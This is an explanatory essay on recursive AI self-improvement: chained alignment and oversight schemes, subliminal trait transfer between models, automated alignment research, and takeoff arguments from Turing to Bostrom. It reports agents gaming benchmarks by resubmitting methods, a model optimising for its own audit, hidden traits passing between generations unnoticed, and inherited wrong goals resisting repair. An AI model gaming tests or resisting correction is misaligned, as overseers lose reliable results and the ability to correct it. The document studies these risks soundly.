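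David A. Wheeler developed a remedy, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler from an independent source.

1. The second compiler builds a new compiler from the suspect compiler's source code. The result may be slower, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
2. This new compiler builds the same source code again.
3. The programmer compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

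If the suspect compiler came from that source code, the two should be identical, because both are what a correct version of the compiler produces from its own source. A difference shows something is wrong, though the cause could be an innocent fault in the procedure. The second compiler can be slow and have plenty of faults, as long as it doesn't have the same hidden flaw.

Wheeler's method assumes that building the same source code twice gives the same result. It shows only that a program matches its source, so someone still has to read the source. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI models, because training a large model twice rarely gives identical parameters and no readable source code sets out everything the model should do. The method is much better suited to the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that runs tests and records the scores. Checking that program is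 still useful, because a hidden fault in it could affect the evaluation of every later model.

### When a developer judges its own progress

AI companies face an institutional version of the same problem, because they build the models, choose the tests, decide what to publish and employ many of the people who interpret the results. METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows in some detail how such self-assessment works.

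Anthropic's report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

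The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and the survey would have looked unanimous. METR also noted that employees learned from the survey's title and introduction that it was meant to help rule a risk level in or out. Another heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". This wording could have encouraged low estimates.

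Five employees initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, as METR pointed out in its original review, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey even if everyone is honest, because nobody asks the other eleven whether they were too optimistic.

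METR also objected that a model could speed up AI development a great deal without completely replacing researchers. AI systems could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction. METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models faster on well-specified tasks concerns this kind of partial automation.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations suggested that the model was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is reasonable, but it comes only after release, so it couldn't help a company decide whether to release its next model.

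METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent. It also suggested tracking measures that might show acceleration earlier, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power. These changes would improve the evidence, but Anthropic would still be collecting it.

METR's independence had limits. Anthropic supplied the confidential evidence and, under the terms of this pilot review, could have vetoed publication. It did not, and it requested no redactions. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

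In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. These were promises, so they are not evidence that embedded evaluation works.

Evaluators inside a company could examine the original survey responses instead of a summary and see a new model before its release. But they would depend on the company for access and might gradually adopt its staff's assumptions. Their value as a check would depend largely on whether they could choose what to investigate and publish their conclusions without the company's permission.

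## Whether each generation can check the next

Outside evaluators have to understand the systems they evaluate, which will become harder if AI systems become much more capable than people. One proposal is that people only need to check the first system on their own. That system helps them check a slightly more capable one, which helps them check the next, and so on. If this works, self-improvement needs external grounding at the start but not at every step.

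*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this plan for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People first confirm that Agent 0 is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Agent 0 then helps gather evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the work each time. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, checking it will never be too hard.

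These agents rely on evidence, so they avoid the Löbian obstacle to proving that a successor is trustworthy. But each agent must be safe and also produce research that others can assess well enough to judge its successor. An agent with good intentions but poor judgement could still lead to an untrustworthy successor.

### How iterated amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave the main formulation of the idea in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They wanted to train a model on questions too hard for a person to answer or mark alone. Their method, iterated amplification, uses a person $H$ and a model $X$.

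1. $H$ takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of $X$ answer the smaller questions.
3. $H$ combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. $X$ trains to produce the combined answer directly.
5. The process repeats with the improved $X$.

At first, $X$ answers at random, so the only useful answers are those $H$ can give unaided. Once $X$ has learned these, $H$ can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns those next. For instance, $H$ might compare two designs for a public transport system by asking separate copies of $X$ about costs, risks and which passengers each design would serve, then deciding how much each consideration matters.

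Each round works only if a person coordinating several copies of $X$ can do better than one copy alone. The advantage can be small, since even answers that are 10 percent better give $X$ something to learn from. But if a problem can't be divided usefully, $X$ stops improving. $X$ must learn the person's standards along with the answers, because nothing else in the process defines a good answer.

Iterated amplification therefore relies on external grounding even after training starts. Christiano and colleagues trained another model to predict $H$'s decisions, which saved a lot of $H$'s time, but they kept collecting new decisions from $H$ because $X$'s answers kept changing.

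They tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, a rule moved each of 64 items to a new position, and $X$ had to predict an item's position after many moves. For 16 moves, the program queried $X$ for the item's position after 8, then for its position after another 8 from there. $X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. The program had to break down only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

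Some errors did carry over. At each level of difficulty, the program and copies of $X$ together were slightly less accurate than $X$ was at the level below, because they needed several correct answers at once. If $X$ answered questions about 8 moves correctly 99 percent of the time, two independent answers would both be correct about 98 percent of the time. The program also received correct answers to the simplest questions throughout. These experiments show that the training process can work, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that people can divide real problems in this way.

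Training a model to imitate good answers doesn't guarantee that it is safe. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which a person, assisted by the model, separately inspects the model whenever it changes.

### How errors add up over a chain

Suppose each handover preserves the intended goals with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and nobody repairs a failure. The chance that the goals survive $n$ handovers is then $0.99^n$, which is about 0.61 for 50 handovers, falls below one half at the 69th, and is about 0.37 for 100. For a 95 percent chance of surviving 100 handovers, the probability of failure at each one could be no more than about 1 in 2,000.

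The result is very different if later generations can repair earlier errors. Suppose a generation that inherits a fault has a chance $r$ of passing on a corrected version. The share $s$ of sound generations settles where new faults and repairs balance:

$$0.01\,s = r(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{r}{r+0.01}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, about 95 percent of generations are sound, however long the chain. This is much better than steady decline, but the other 5 percent could still do serious damage. A fault would also last five generations on average, so repair might come too late.

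Whether repair is possible depends on the fault. A system with the right goals has a reason to look for mistakes in its calculations. But if it has inherited the wrong goal, it would judge any repair by that goal and might resist being repaired, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. Correcting it would take something that still reflected the original goal, such as people, a sealed test or an unchanged earlier model. Each of these would be external grounding supplied after the start.

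If nothing repairs inherited errors, the first calculation applies, but it may be too optimistic. A faulty generation could be worse at checking its successor, or the systems could become harder to check. If the chance of failure started at 1 percent and doubled at each handover, the goals would have only an 18 percent chance of surviving seven handovers. If it halved each time, they would have at least a 98 percent chance of surviving any number. The goals' survival therefore depends mostly on whether checking improves faster than the systems become harder to check.

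The handovers may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the checking method has a basic flaw that makes it fail every time, and otherwise it always works. Each handover still has a 1 percent chance of failure, but the goals have a 99 percent chance of surviving a hundred handovers. But if the flaw exists, later generations using the same method won't find it.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect few errors to be corrected, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but in alignment, people might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers that the safety assessment was wrong. The errors that both reviewers and agents miss are also the most likely to remain. This argument applies best to faults that stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to do harm, because developers can still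 find and fix faults that show up earlier in weaker systems.

### Whether smaller steps help

Smaller gaps between generations make each check easier, but more checks have to succeed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study this trade-off by treating each check as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it. They rate both players with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer with score $E_G$ beats an opponent with score $E_H$ with probability

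$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Suppose also that the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both players are equally capable.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
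|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 | 200 points | 76 percent | 58 percent |
| 4 | 100 points | 85 percent | 52 percent |
| 10 | 40 points | 89 percent | 31 percent |

Two steps work best here. Shrinking the gap further helps less and less, because the overseer would win only 91 percent of the time even with no gap.

Engels and colleagues then estimated the scores of real language models in four games. In debate, two models argued opposite sides of a question over three rounds, and a third judged which side was right. More capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge, which is encouraging. Even so, the estimated chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points more capable was only 51.7 percent with the best number of steps, while a judge choosing at random would be right in half of single debates.

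The researchers measured only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They point out that in reality one step may affect the next, which could make errors accumulate or shrink.

### What weak supervisors can teach strong models

A chain also needs weaker systems to train stronger ones without passing on all their mistakes. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some errors. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and measured how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

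$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student would have recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model (GPT-2 was released four years earlier). It recovered nearly 80 percent after a change to the training objective. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that this change strengthens the large model's confidence in its own predictions. That helps when the large model is right and its supervisor is wrong, but it could also help the large model keep a goal that the supervision was meant to correct.

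The method worked much less well for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to teaching a model what people want. Burns and colleagues also warn that human writing may already have taught GPT-4 how to do the tasks well. A model that surpassed people could not learn its most advanced abilities from human examples.

Some evidence suggests that intermediate steps help. Burns and colleagues got their best results on chess puzzles when each model supervised the next larger one. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examined whether strong models misbehave in areas where their supervisors lack the knowledge to judge them. Adding an intermediate model reduced the misbehavior and improved overall performance, perhaps because it had some knowledge that the weakest model lacked. These chains were short, and the researchers had correct answers to measure the results against.

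### How hidden traits can pass between models

In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

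*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that subliminal learning occurs when teacher and student share a base model, the model each started from before further training. Much of the effect depends on the few places where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often also pick up traits related to the teacher's. If each generation wrote training data for the next, a person could read every line and still miss a trait passing between them. Good traits could pass this way too, but nobody would be choosing which ones.

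It is unclear how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models with public parameters and found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters. The effect weakened when the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

The effect also depended heavily on the instructions the model received. In one case, a student model chose the wolf as its favourite animal up to 50 percent of the time when the instructions in training and testing matched, compared with 9 percent for the original model. When the test instructions named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the figure never exceeded 20 percent. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's training methods, although Cloud's group had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI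 models.

A trait may also pass through a judge's scores, which matters when each model in a chain evaluates its successor. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented words or numbers and trained them on scores from a judge that favoured a particular animal. The students never saw anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 48 set-ups, their preferences shifted towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and a typical one changed the odds between two animals by about 7 percent. When the judge came from a different model family from the students, Kim and Choi detected no transfer. Using unrelated models as judges may therefore help, but a judge without hidden traits can still overlook a fault.

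### What automated alignment researchers have done

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the alignment research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared their results.

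For each failure, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one benchmark. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise this way.

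The researchers also collected 30 ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably benefited from some luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

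In a separate test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents could choose promising methods themselves once someone had defined the problem.

People chose the ten failures, selected and validated the benchmarks, and decided how much loss of general ability would disqualify a method. Programs and language models scored the results, but the agents could not change the tests or see their questions, so the benchmarks served as anchors.

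This protection was useful because some agents cheated. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of the 39, agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. The true number could be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspected cases and may share the agents' blind spots.

One experiment came closer to a step in the proposed chain. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, it had optimised for the same audit that produced its final score, so the result may overstate the improvement.

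The study is good evidence that AI systems can speed up alignment work when people have supplied sound tests. But it shows only one step, because the newly trained version of Opus 4.8 did not go on to align a successor, and nobody tested whether it would do so reliably. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and such failures may be the most important ones in more capable systems.

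In a stronger experiment, researchers would put a known fault in the first model and let each generation choose the tests for the next. They would then examine the last model with tests that no generation had seen. If the fault was gone and no new ones had appeared, that would be evidence that the chain could repair its own errors.

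## Historical arguments about when self-improvement sustains itself

Even if every generation of AI systems could check the next, progress would speed up only if each generation were also better at producing its successor. People have argued since 1950 about what that would take. Most describe a threshold below which improvement dies out and above which it keeps itself going, but they differ on what has to cross it and how much help comes from outside.

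### Turing's critical pile

Turing (1950) compared a mind to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces less than one further idea on average. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

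Suppose each idea leads to $k$ new ones on average. If $k$ is below 1, a single idea from outside eventually produces a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

ideas, counting itself. That is 2 ideas when $k = 0.5$, 10 when $k = 0.9$ and 100 when $k = 0.99$. When $k$ reaches 1, the total has no limit.

A mind below the threshold can still make steady progress if it keeps receiving ideas from outside. With $k = 0.9$ and one outside idea per round, its output settles at ten ideas per round. Steady progress therefore doesn't show that a process has passed the threshold, because the process may just be multiplying what it receives.

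The comparison also leaves out that ideas, unlike neutrons, differ in quality. A mind that turned every idea into two false ones would be supercritical without learning anything, so something has to sort the good ideas from the bad. Turing did not claim to have proved much, and called the comparison one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

Turing's practical plan relied heavily on outside help. He estimated that about 60 people working at his own rate would need 50 years to program an adult mind. He suggested programming a child's mind and educating it instead, which Hall later put at less than 1 percent of the effort. An experimenter would try out different child machines and keep those that learned best, so the experimenter's judgement would take the place of natural selection. Turing also noted that a teacher who used only rewards and punishments could convey no more information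 than the number of rewards and punishments given, so he wanted the machine to understand instructions in some language as well.

### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

In 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann gave five lectures at the University of Illinois on his theory of machines that build other machines. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for a level of complexity beyond which machines could reproduce without outside control and perhaps become more complex.

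Von Neumann observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and that a machine that builds another apparently needs a complete description of it as well as instructions for the work. Complexity should therefore fall from one generation to the next, yet living things have descended from much simpler ones. He concluded that machines below a critical size can make only things simpler than themselves, while larger ones can make things at least as complex as themselves. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that above this size the process could become "explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of elementary parts.

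He also worked out how a machine could reproduce. His design has four pieces:

1. a constructor, which builds any machine from its description;
2. a copier, which duplicates descriptions;
3. a controller, which has the copier duplicate the description, has the constructor build a machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine;
4. a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

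The new machine can repeat the process. If the description also includes a part that the parent lacks, the offspring will have that part and so be more complicated than its parent.

But the extra complexity was already in the description, so Mahoney's bound on programs that rewrite themselves still applies to the design. A new description has to come from someone who writes it or from a random change to an old one. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be fatal, though a change to the extra part alone would be inherited. Whether such a change was an improvement would depend on the surroundings, since von Neumann, like Ashby, thought no machine was good or bad in itself. He also assumed a practically unlimited supply of parts. Passing his threshold allows complexity to grow, but it doesn't make the more complex machines more useful.

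A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, formalizes the idea. It ranks systems by their ability to generate others and proves that in most cases each descendant ranks strictly lower than its parent. It also proves that a threshold exists.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the threshold just above human ability. His argument takes only a few lines:

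1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".
4. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

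The third step works once. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design something better than itself. An explosion requires the step to work repeatedly, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies as an implicit part of the argument. Each new machine has to be better specifically at designing machines, and the next improvement must not be so much harder to find that the added difficulty cancels this advantage.

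The comparison with "any man" has a second gap, because nobody designs a modern computer alone. A machine could beat every individual engineer and still do worse than ten thousand of them working together, with their instruments and factories. Good also treated design as purely intellectual work, but someone has to manufacture a new chip to find out whether it performs as expected. His argument in effect assumes that such inputs are cheap or plentiful enough not to hold the machine back.

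### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

By 2007, researchers had spent half a century trying to build programs that could keep learning. Hall reports that many in the field had come to regard the idea of unlimited self-improvement as a mistake, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy". Program after program had improved for a while and then stopped at a disappointingly low level.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the Advice Taker in 1958. It led to much work on logic and planning but never showed the general learning ability he wanted. A long line of general-purpose systems, from GPS to SOAR, did no better. According to Hall, programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a field their programmers had defined, and more general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. Research on programs that write programs had mostly died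 out by the time Hall was writing. Genetic programming survived, but it reached the same limit on complexity as AM and Eurisko.

Hall accepted that these programs had failed but doubted that every possible program must fail. A computer with a few basic abilities can run any program, given enough time and memory. He asked whether there might be a similar level of learning ability, which he called universality, at which a program could improve itself without limit. He pointed out that living cells reproduce although no factory does, so the lack of a working machine doesn't prove that one is impossible.

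Human-level intelligence might not be enough for self-improvement to sustain itself. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably build another, but that doesn't mean it can build a better one. Greater speed might not be enough either. Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run 1,000 times as fast as a person and could write a book in two or three hours. Even at that speed, there could be a limit to what the program could understand.

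One argument against universality is that any learner fast enough to be useful would be limited by its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some explanations to others. Every learner needs such a bias because any set of observations fits countless explanations. A strong bias speeds up learning but narrows what can be learned, while a weak one leaves too many possibilities open for the learner to solve sizeable problems.

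Hall replied that an individual scientist may have the wrong bias and never get past it, but a scientific community can try many biases and eventually find one that "matches the structure of some part of reality". He saw no upper bound on what science could learn in the long run. He argued that if a machine could do what one scientist does, a large enough group of such machines could do what science does, and would be universal.

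### Whether science is an example of self-improvement

Science has not stalled, so Hall is right that a learning system doesn't have to stall. But science is poor evidence that a system can keep improving without outside input, because in Hall's own account the winning bias is the one that matches reality, and scientists don't decide which bias that is.

Hall mentions Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912 against the orthodoxy of his field. Most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor found magnetic patterns that a spreading sea floor would explain. A thousand researchers like Wegener, thinking a thousand times as fast, might have defended the theory better, but they would still have needed the survey data.

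Mathematics is a better example for Hall, since it has also grown for centuries and depends much less on observation. But mathematicians still rely on others with different blind spots to find their mistakes, so Hall's argument depends on a varied community. Running more copies of one AI system doesn't supply that variety. A thousand copies could all have the same bias, in which case they would search the space of possible biases no better than a single copy.

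Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared. He thought unlimited feedback would need a whole community of machines as capable as research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction looks poor now that language models write and improve code, including some of the code that trains them. This removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay but doesn't affect his claim that a community is necessary.

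### One mind or a whole economy

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. Both expected drastic change. As Haggstrom (2013) explains, Hanson thought people would learn to run copies of human brains as software, which would quickly transform the labour market and the whole economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to a scenario in which each AI builds a smarter one, producing within weeks or even hours an AI that could take over the world.

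Yudkowsky argued that past progress was slow because people improved their tools and methods but not the most important part, their brains, which are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI, he argued, could rewrite the equivalent of its brain, and could apply a single insight to everything it did afterwards, including its search for further insights. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes one of his posts as concluding that a process good at developing other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when turned on itself, and is extremely unlikely to advance at anything like a human pace.

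This prediction is plausible for a system that relies only on its own ideas. Unless its feedback is very close to the critical level, its gains will either shrink towards nothing or grow rapidly. But a subcritical pile with a steady supply of neutrons reacts at a steady rate, and a self-improving system could behave in the same way if people kept supplying it with ideas, data and chips. Progress at a roughly human pace would then be unsurprising.

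Hanson's main objection was that innovation usually consists of many small improvements scattered across an economy. Firms and countries get most of what they use from others. In a post called "Shared AI Wins", he argued that AI projects that shared their work would beat those that didn't.

Suppose the leading project makes five improvements a month and each of 99 rivals makes one. If every project can use all of them, each gains 104 a month. If only the leader keeps its work secret, it gains 104 and each rival gains 99, so its advantage is small. But if an improvement works only in the system that discovered it, the leader gains five and each rival gains one. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore depends largely on how easily improvements move from one system to another. In Hanson's view the leader depends on everyone else's work, while in Yudkowsky's it soon needs little except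 its own insights and enough computing power.

Modern language models fit neither picture well. They learned from text that a whole civilisation wrote, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But a developer can apply a single improvement to every copy of a model at once, which an economy of separate firms can't do.

The argument continued for years. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing on recursive self-improvement had relied too much on one very powerful abstraction. He worried that such abstractions get much messier when applied to the real world. Even if a threshold exists, a real system might spend a long time near it, and people could use that time to learn and prepare.

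### The compiler that compiles itself

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang returned to the subject in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". One of his examples is an optimising compiler that compiles itself. Let $s$ be the compiler's source code, which specifies how to turn any program into fast machine code, and let $f(s)$ be the machine code that results from applying this specification to $s$ itself.

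Start with $P_0$, a slow working version of the compiler that takes 100 seconds to compile $s$. Its output is $P_1 = f(s)$, which does the same job in 80 seconds. Now use $P_1$ to compile $s$ again. It follows the same specification as $P_0$, only faster, so

$$P_2 = P_1(s) = f(s) = P_1.$$

The second pass produces the same program as the first, so $P_1$ is a fixed point, and the compiler will never take less than 80 seconds however often the process runs. Yampolskiy's compiler also reaches a fixed point, after a few more passes.

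Yudkowsky had replied to this example in 2008, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He agreed that a self-optimising compiler speeds itself up once and stops, and compared it to buying a single bond. An investor who holds bonds at 5 percent interest and keeps reinvesting 80 percent of the interest increases their holdings by 4 percent a year, doubling them about every 18 years. An AI that used each gain to find the next would be like this investor, so we can infer little about it from the compiler's failure.

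Reinvesting gains isn't enough by itself to sustain self-improvement, though. Suppose each version of a compiler spends one hour searching for ways to speed up its own code, so faster versions can search more. The original makes its successor 25 percent faster, and every doubling of the amount searched makes the result another 10 percent faster. Successive versions run at 1.25, 1.289 and 1.294 times the original speed, and later ones never reach 1.3 because each gain adds too little to the next to keep the process going.

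If every doubling of the search doubled the speed of the result, each version would be 25 percent faster than the one before, indefinitely. To sustain its improvement, the compiler therefore needs speed gains at least proportional to the extra search, and working on its own code doesn't guarantee them.

In the bond example, the return is guaranteed because the interest rate stays at 5 percent however much the investor buys. The investor also depends on an outside input, since the interest comes from borrowers who earn the money somewhere else. Chiang's example shows that working on itself isn't enough to keep a program improving, but as Yudkowsky's reply shows, that doesn't rule out a program that keeps improving. Whether a program does so depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and neither example can establish that rate for AI research.

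### Chalmers's premise and Chollet's objection

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the assumption about returns explicitly. In Yampolskiy's summary, Chalmers argues that if an AI system can produce a slightly more capable one, repeating the process enough times leads to superintelligence. The argument depends on a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation of AI systems.

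A small change to this premise makes a large difference. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, the 25th successor is about 11 times as capable as the original system. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, no successor will be more than about 21 percent better than the original. In an intermediate case, the gains are 10 percent divided by the number of the generation, so 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent. Capability then has no ceiling, but even the millionth successor is only about four times as capable as the original. Showing that improvement can continue forever is therefore not enough to show that it will lead to an explosion.

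François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejected the idea behind the premise in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so it is not a quantity that can grow by itself inside a brain or a program. People do much of their thinking with the help of language, books and computers, and a person with an exceptional brain who grew up without any culture would not invent much. If he is right, the proportionality thesis fails, because unchanged surroundings might soon limit a better program.

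One reply is that an AI system can use the same surroundings. It can read the books, use the computers and exchange results with many other AI systems, which might develop something like a culture of their own. Chollet's argument doesn't put the limit at the human level. But in many fields, the system would still need experiments to get far beyond what people already know.

Hall and Chollet both started from the observation that communities accumulate far more knowledge than any individual could. Hall concluded that a community of machines could improve without limit, while Chollet concluded that no single machine would outpace civilisation by redesigning its own mind. Both could be right, since an economy full of AI systems might advance very quickly even if no single system could do so alone. Hanson had argued something close to this.

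### Bostrom's crossover point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave outside help an explicit place in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described the speed of improvement as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R},$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is optimisation power and $R$ is recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The crossover is the point beyond which most of the optimisation power comes from the system itself.

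Whether a system does most of the work on itself (the crossover) is a separate question from whether that work speeds up further progress (Turing's critical level), though the two are easy to confuse. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the idea that an AI starts to improve itself rapidly once it passes some threshold.

In the example below, people always supply 100 units of effort, and the system supplies a number of units equal to its capability. In the third column, recalcitrance stays at 1,000. In the last column, it doubles whenever capability doubles.

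| Capability | System's share of the effort | Speed with constant recalcitrance | Speed with rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 percent | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 50 percent | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 67 percent | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 80 percent | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The crossover comes at a capability of 100 in both cases. With constant recalcitrance, improvement speeds up both before and after it. With rising recalcitrance, improvement keeps slowing down after the crossover, even though the system does more and more of the work. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around the crossover, which would make a fast takeoff likely, but the equation doesn't imply this. Anyone can make the equation fit any history of progress by choosing a suitable value of $R$ at each moment, so it is useful for prediction only if we can independently estimate how hard the next improvement will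 be.

The equation also adds up all effort as if it were interchangeable. In this example, people supply only a fifth of the effort at a capability of 400. If that fifth includes the tests used to decide which changes to keep, losing it could reduce progress by much more than a fifth.

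## Growth models and the evidence from AI laboratories

Bostrom's equation can fit any history because it doesn't specify how hard the next improvement will be. Economists who study AI research use a model that ties this difficulty to how advanced the software already is. In principle, this lets them estimate whether self-improvement would speed up or die out.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

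Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how little computing power, or compute, it needs to train a model to a given ability. Let $R$ be the research effort that goes into improving it. In the standard model, $A$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52 percent. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate by about 29 percent for the same effort.

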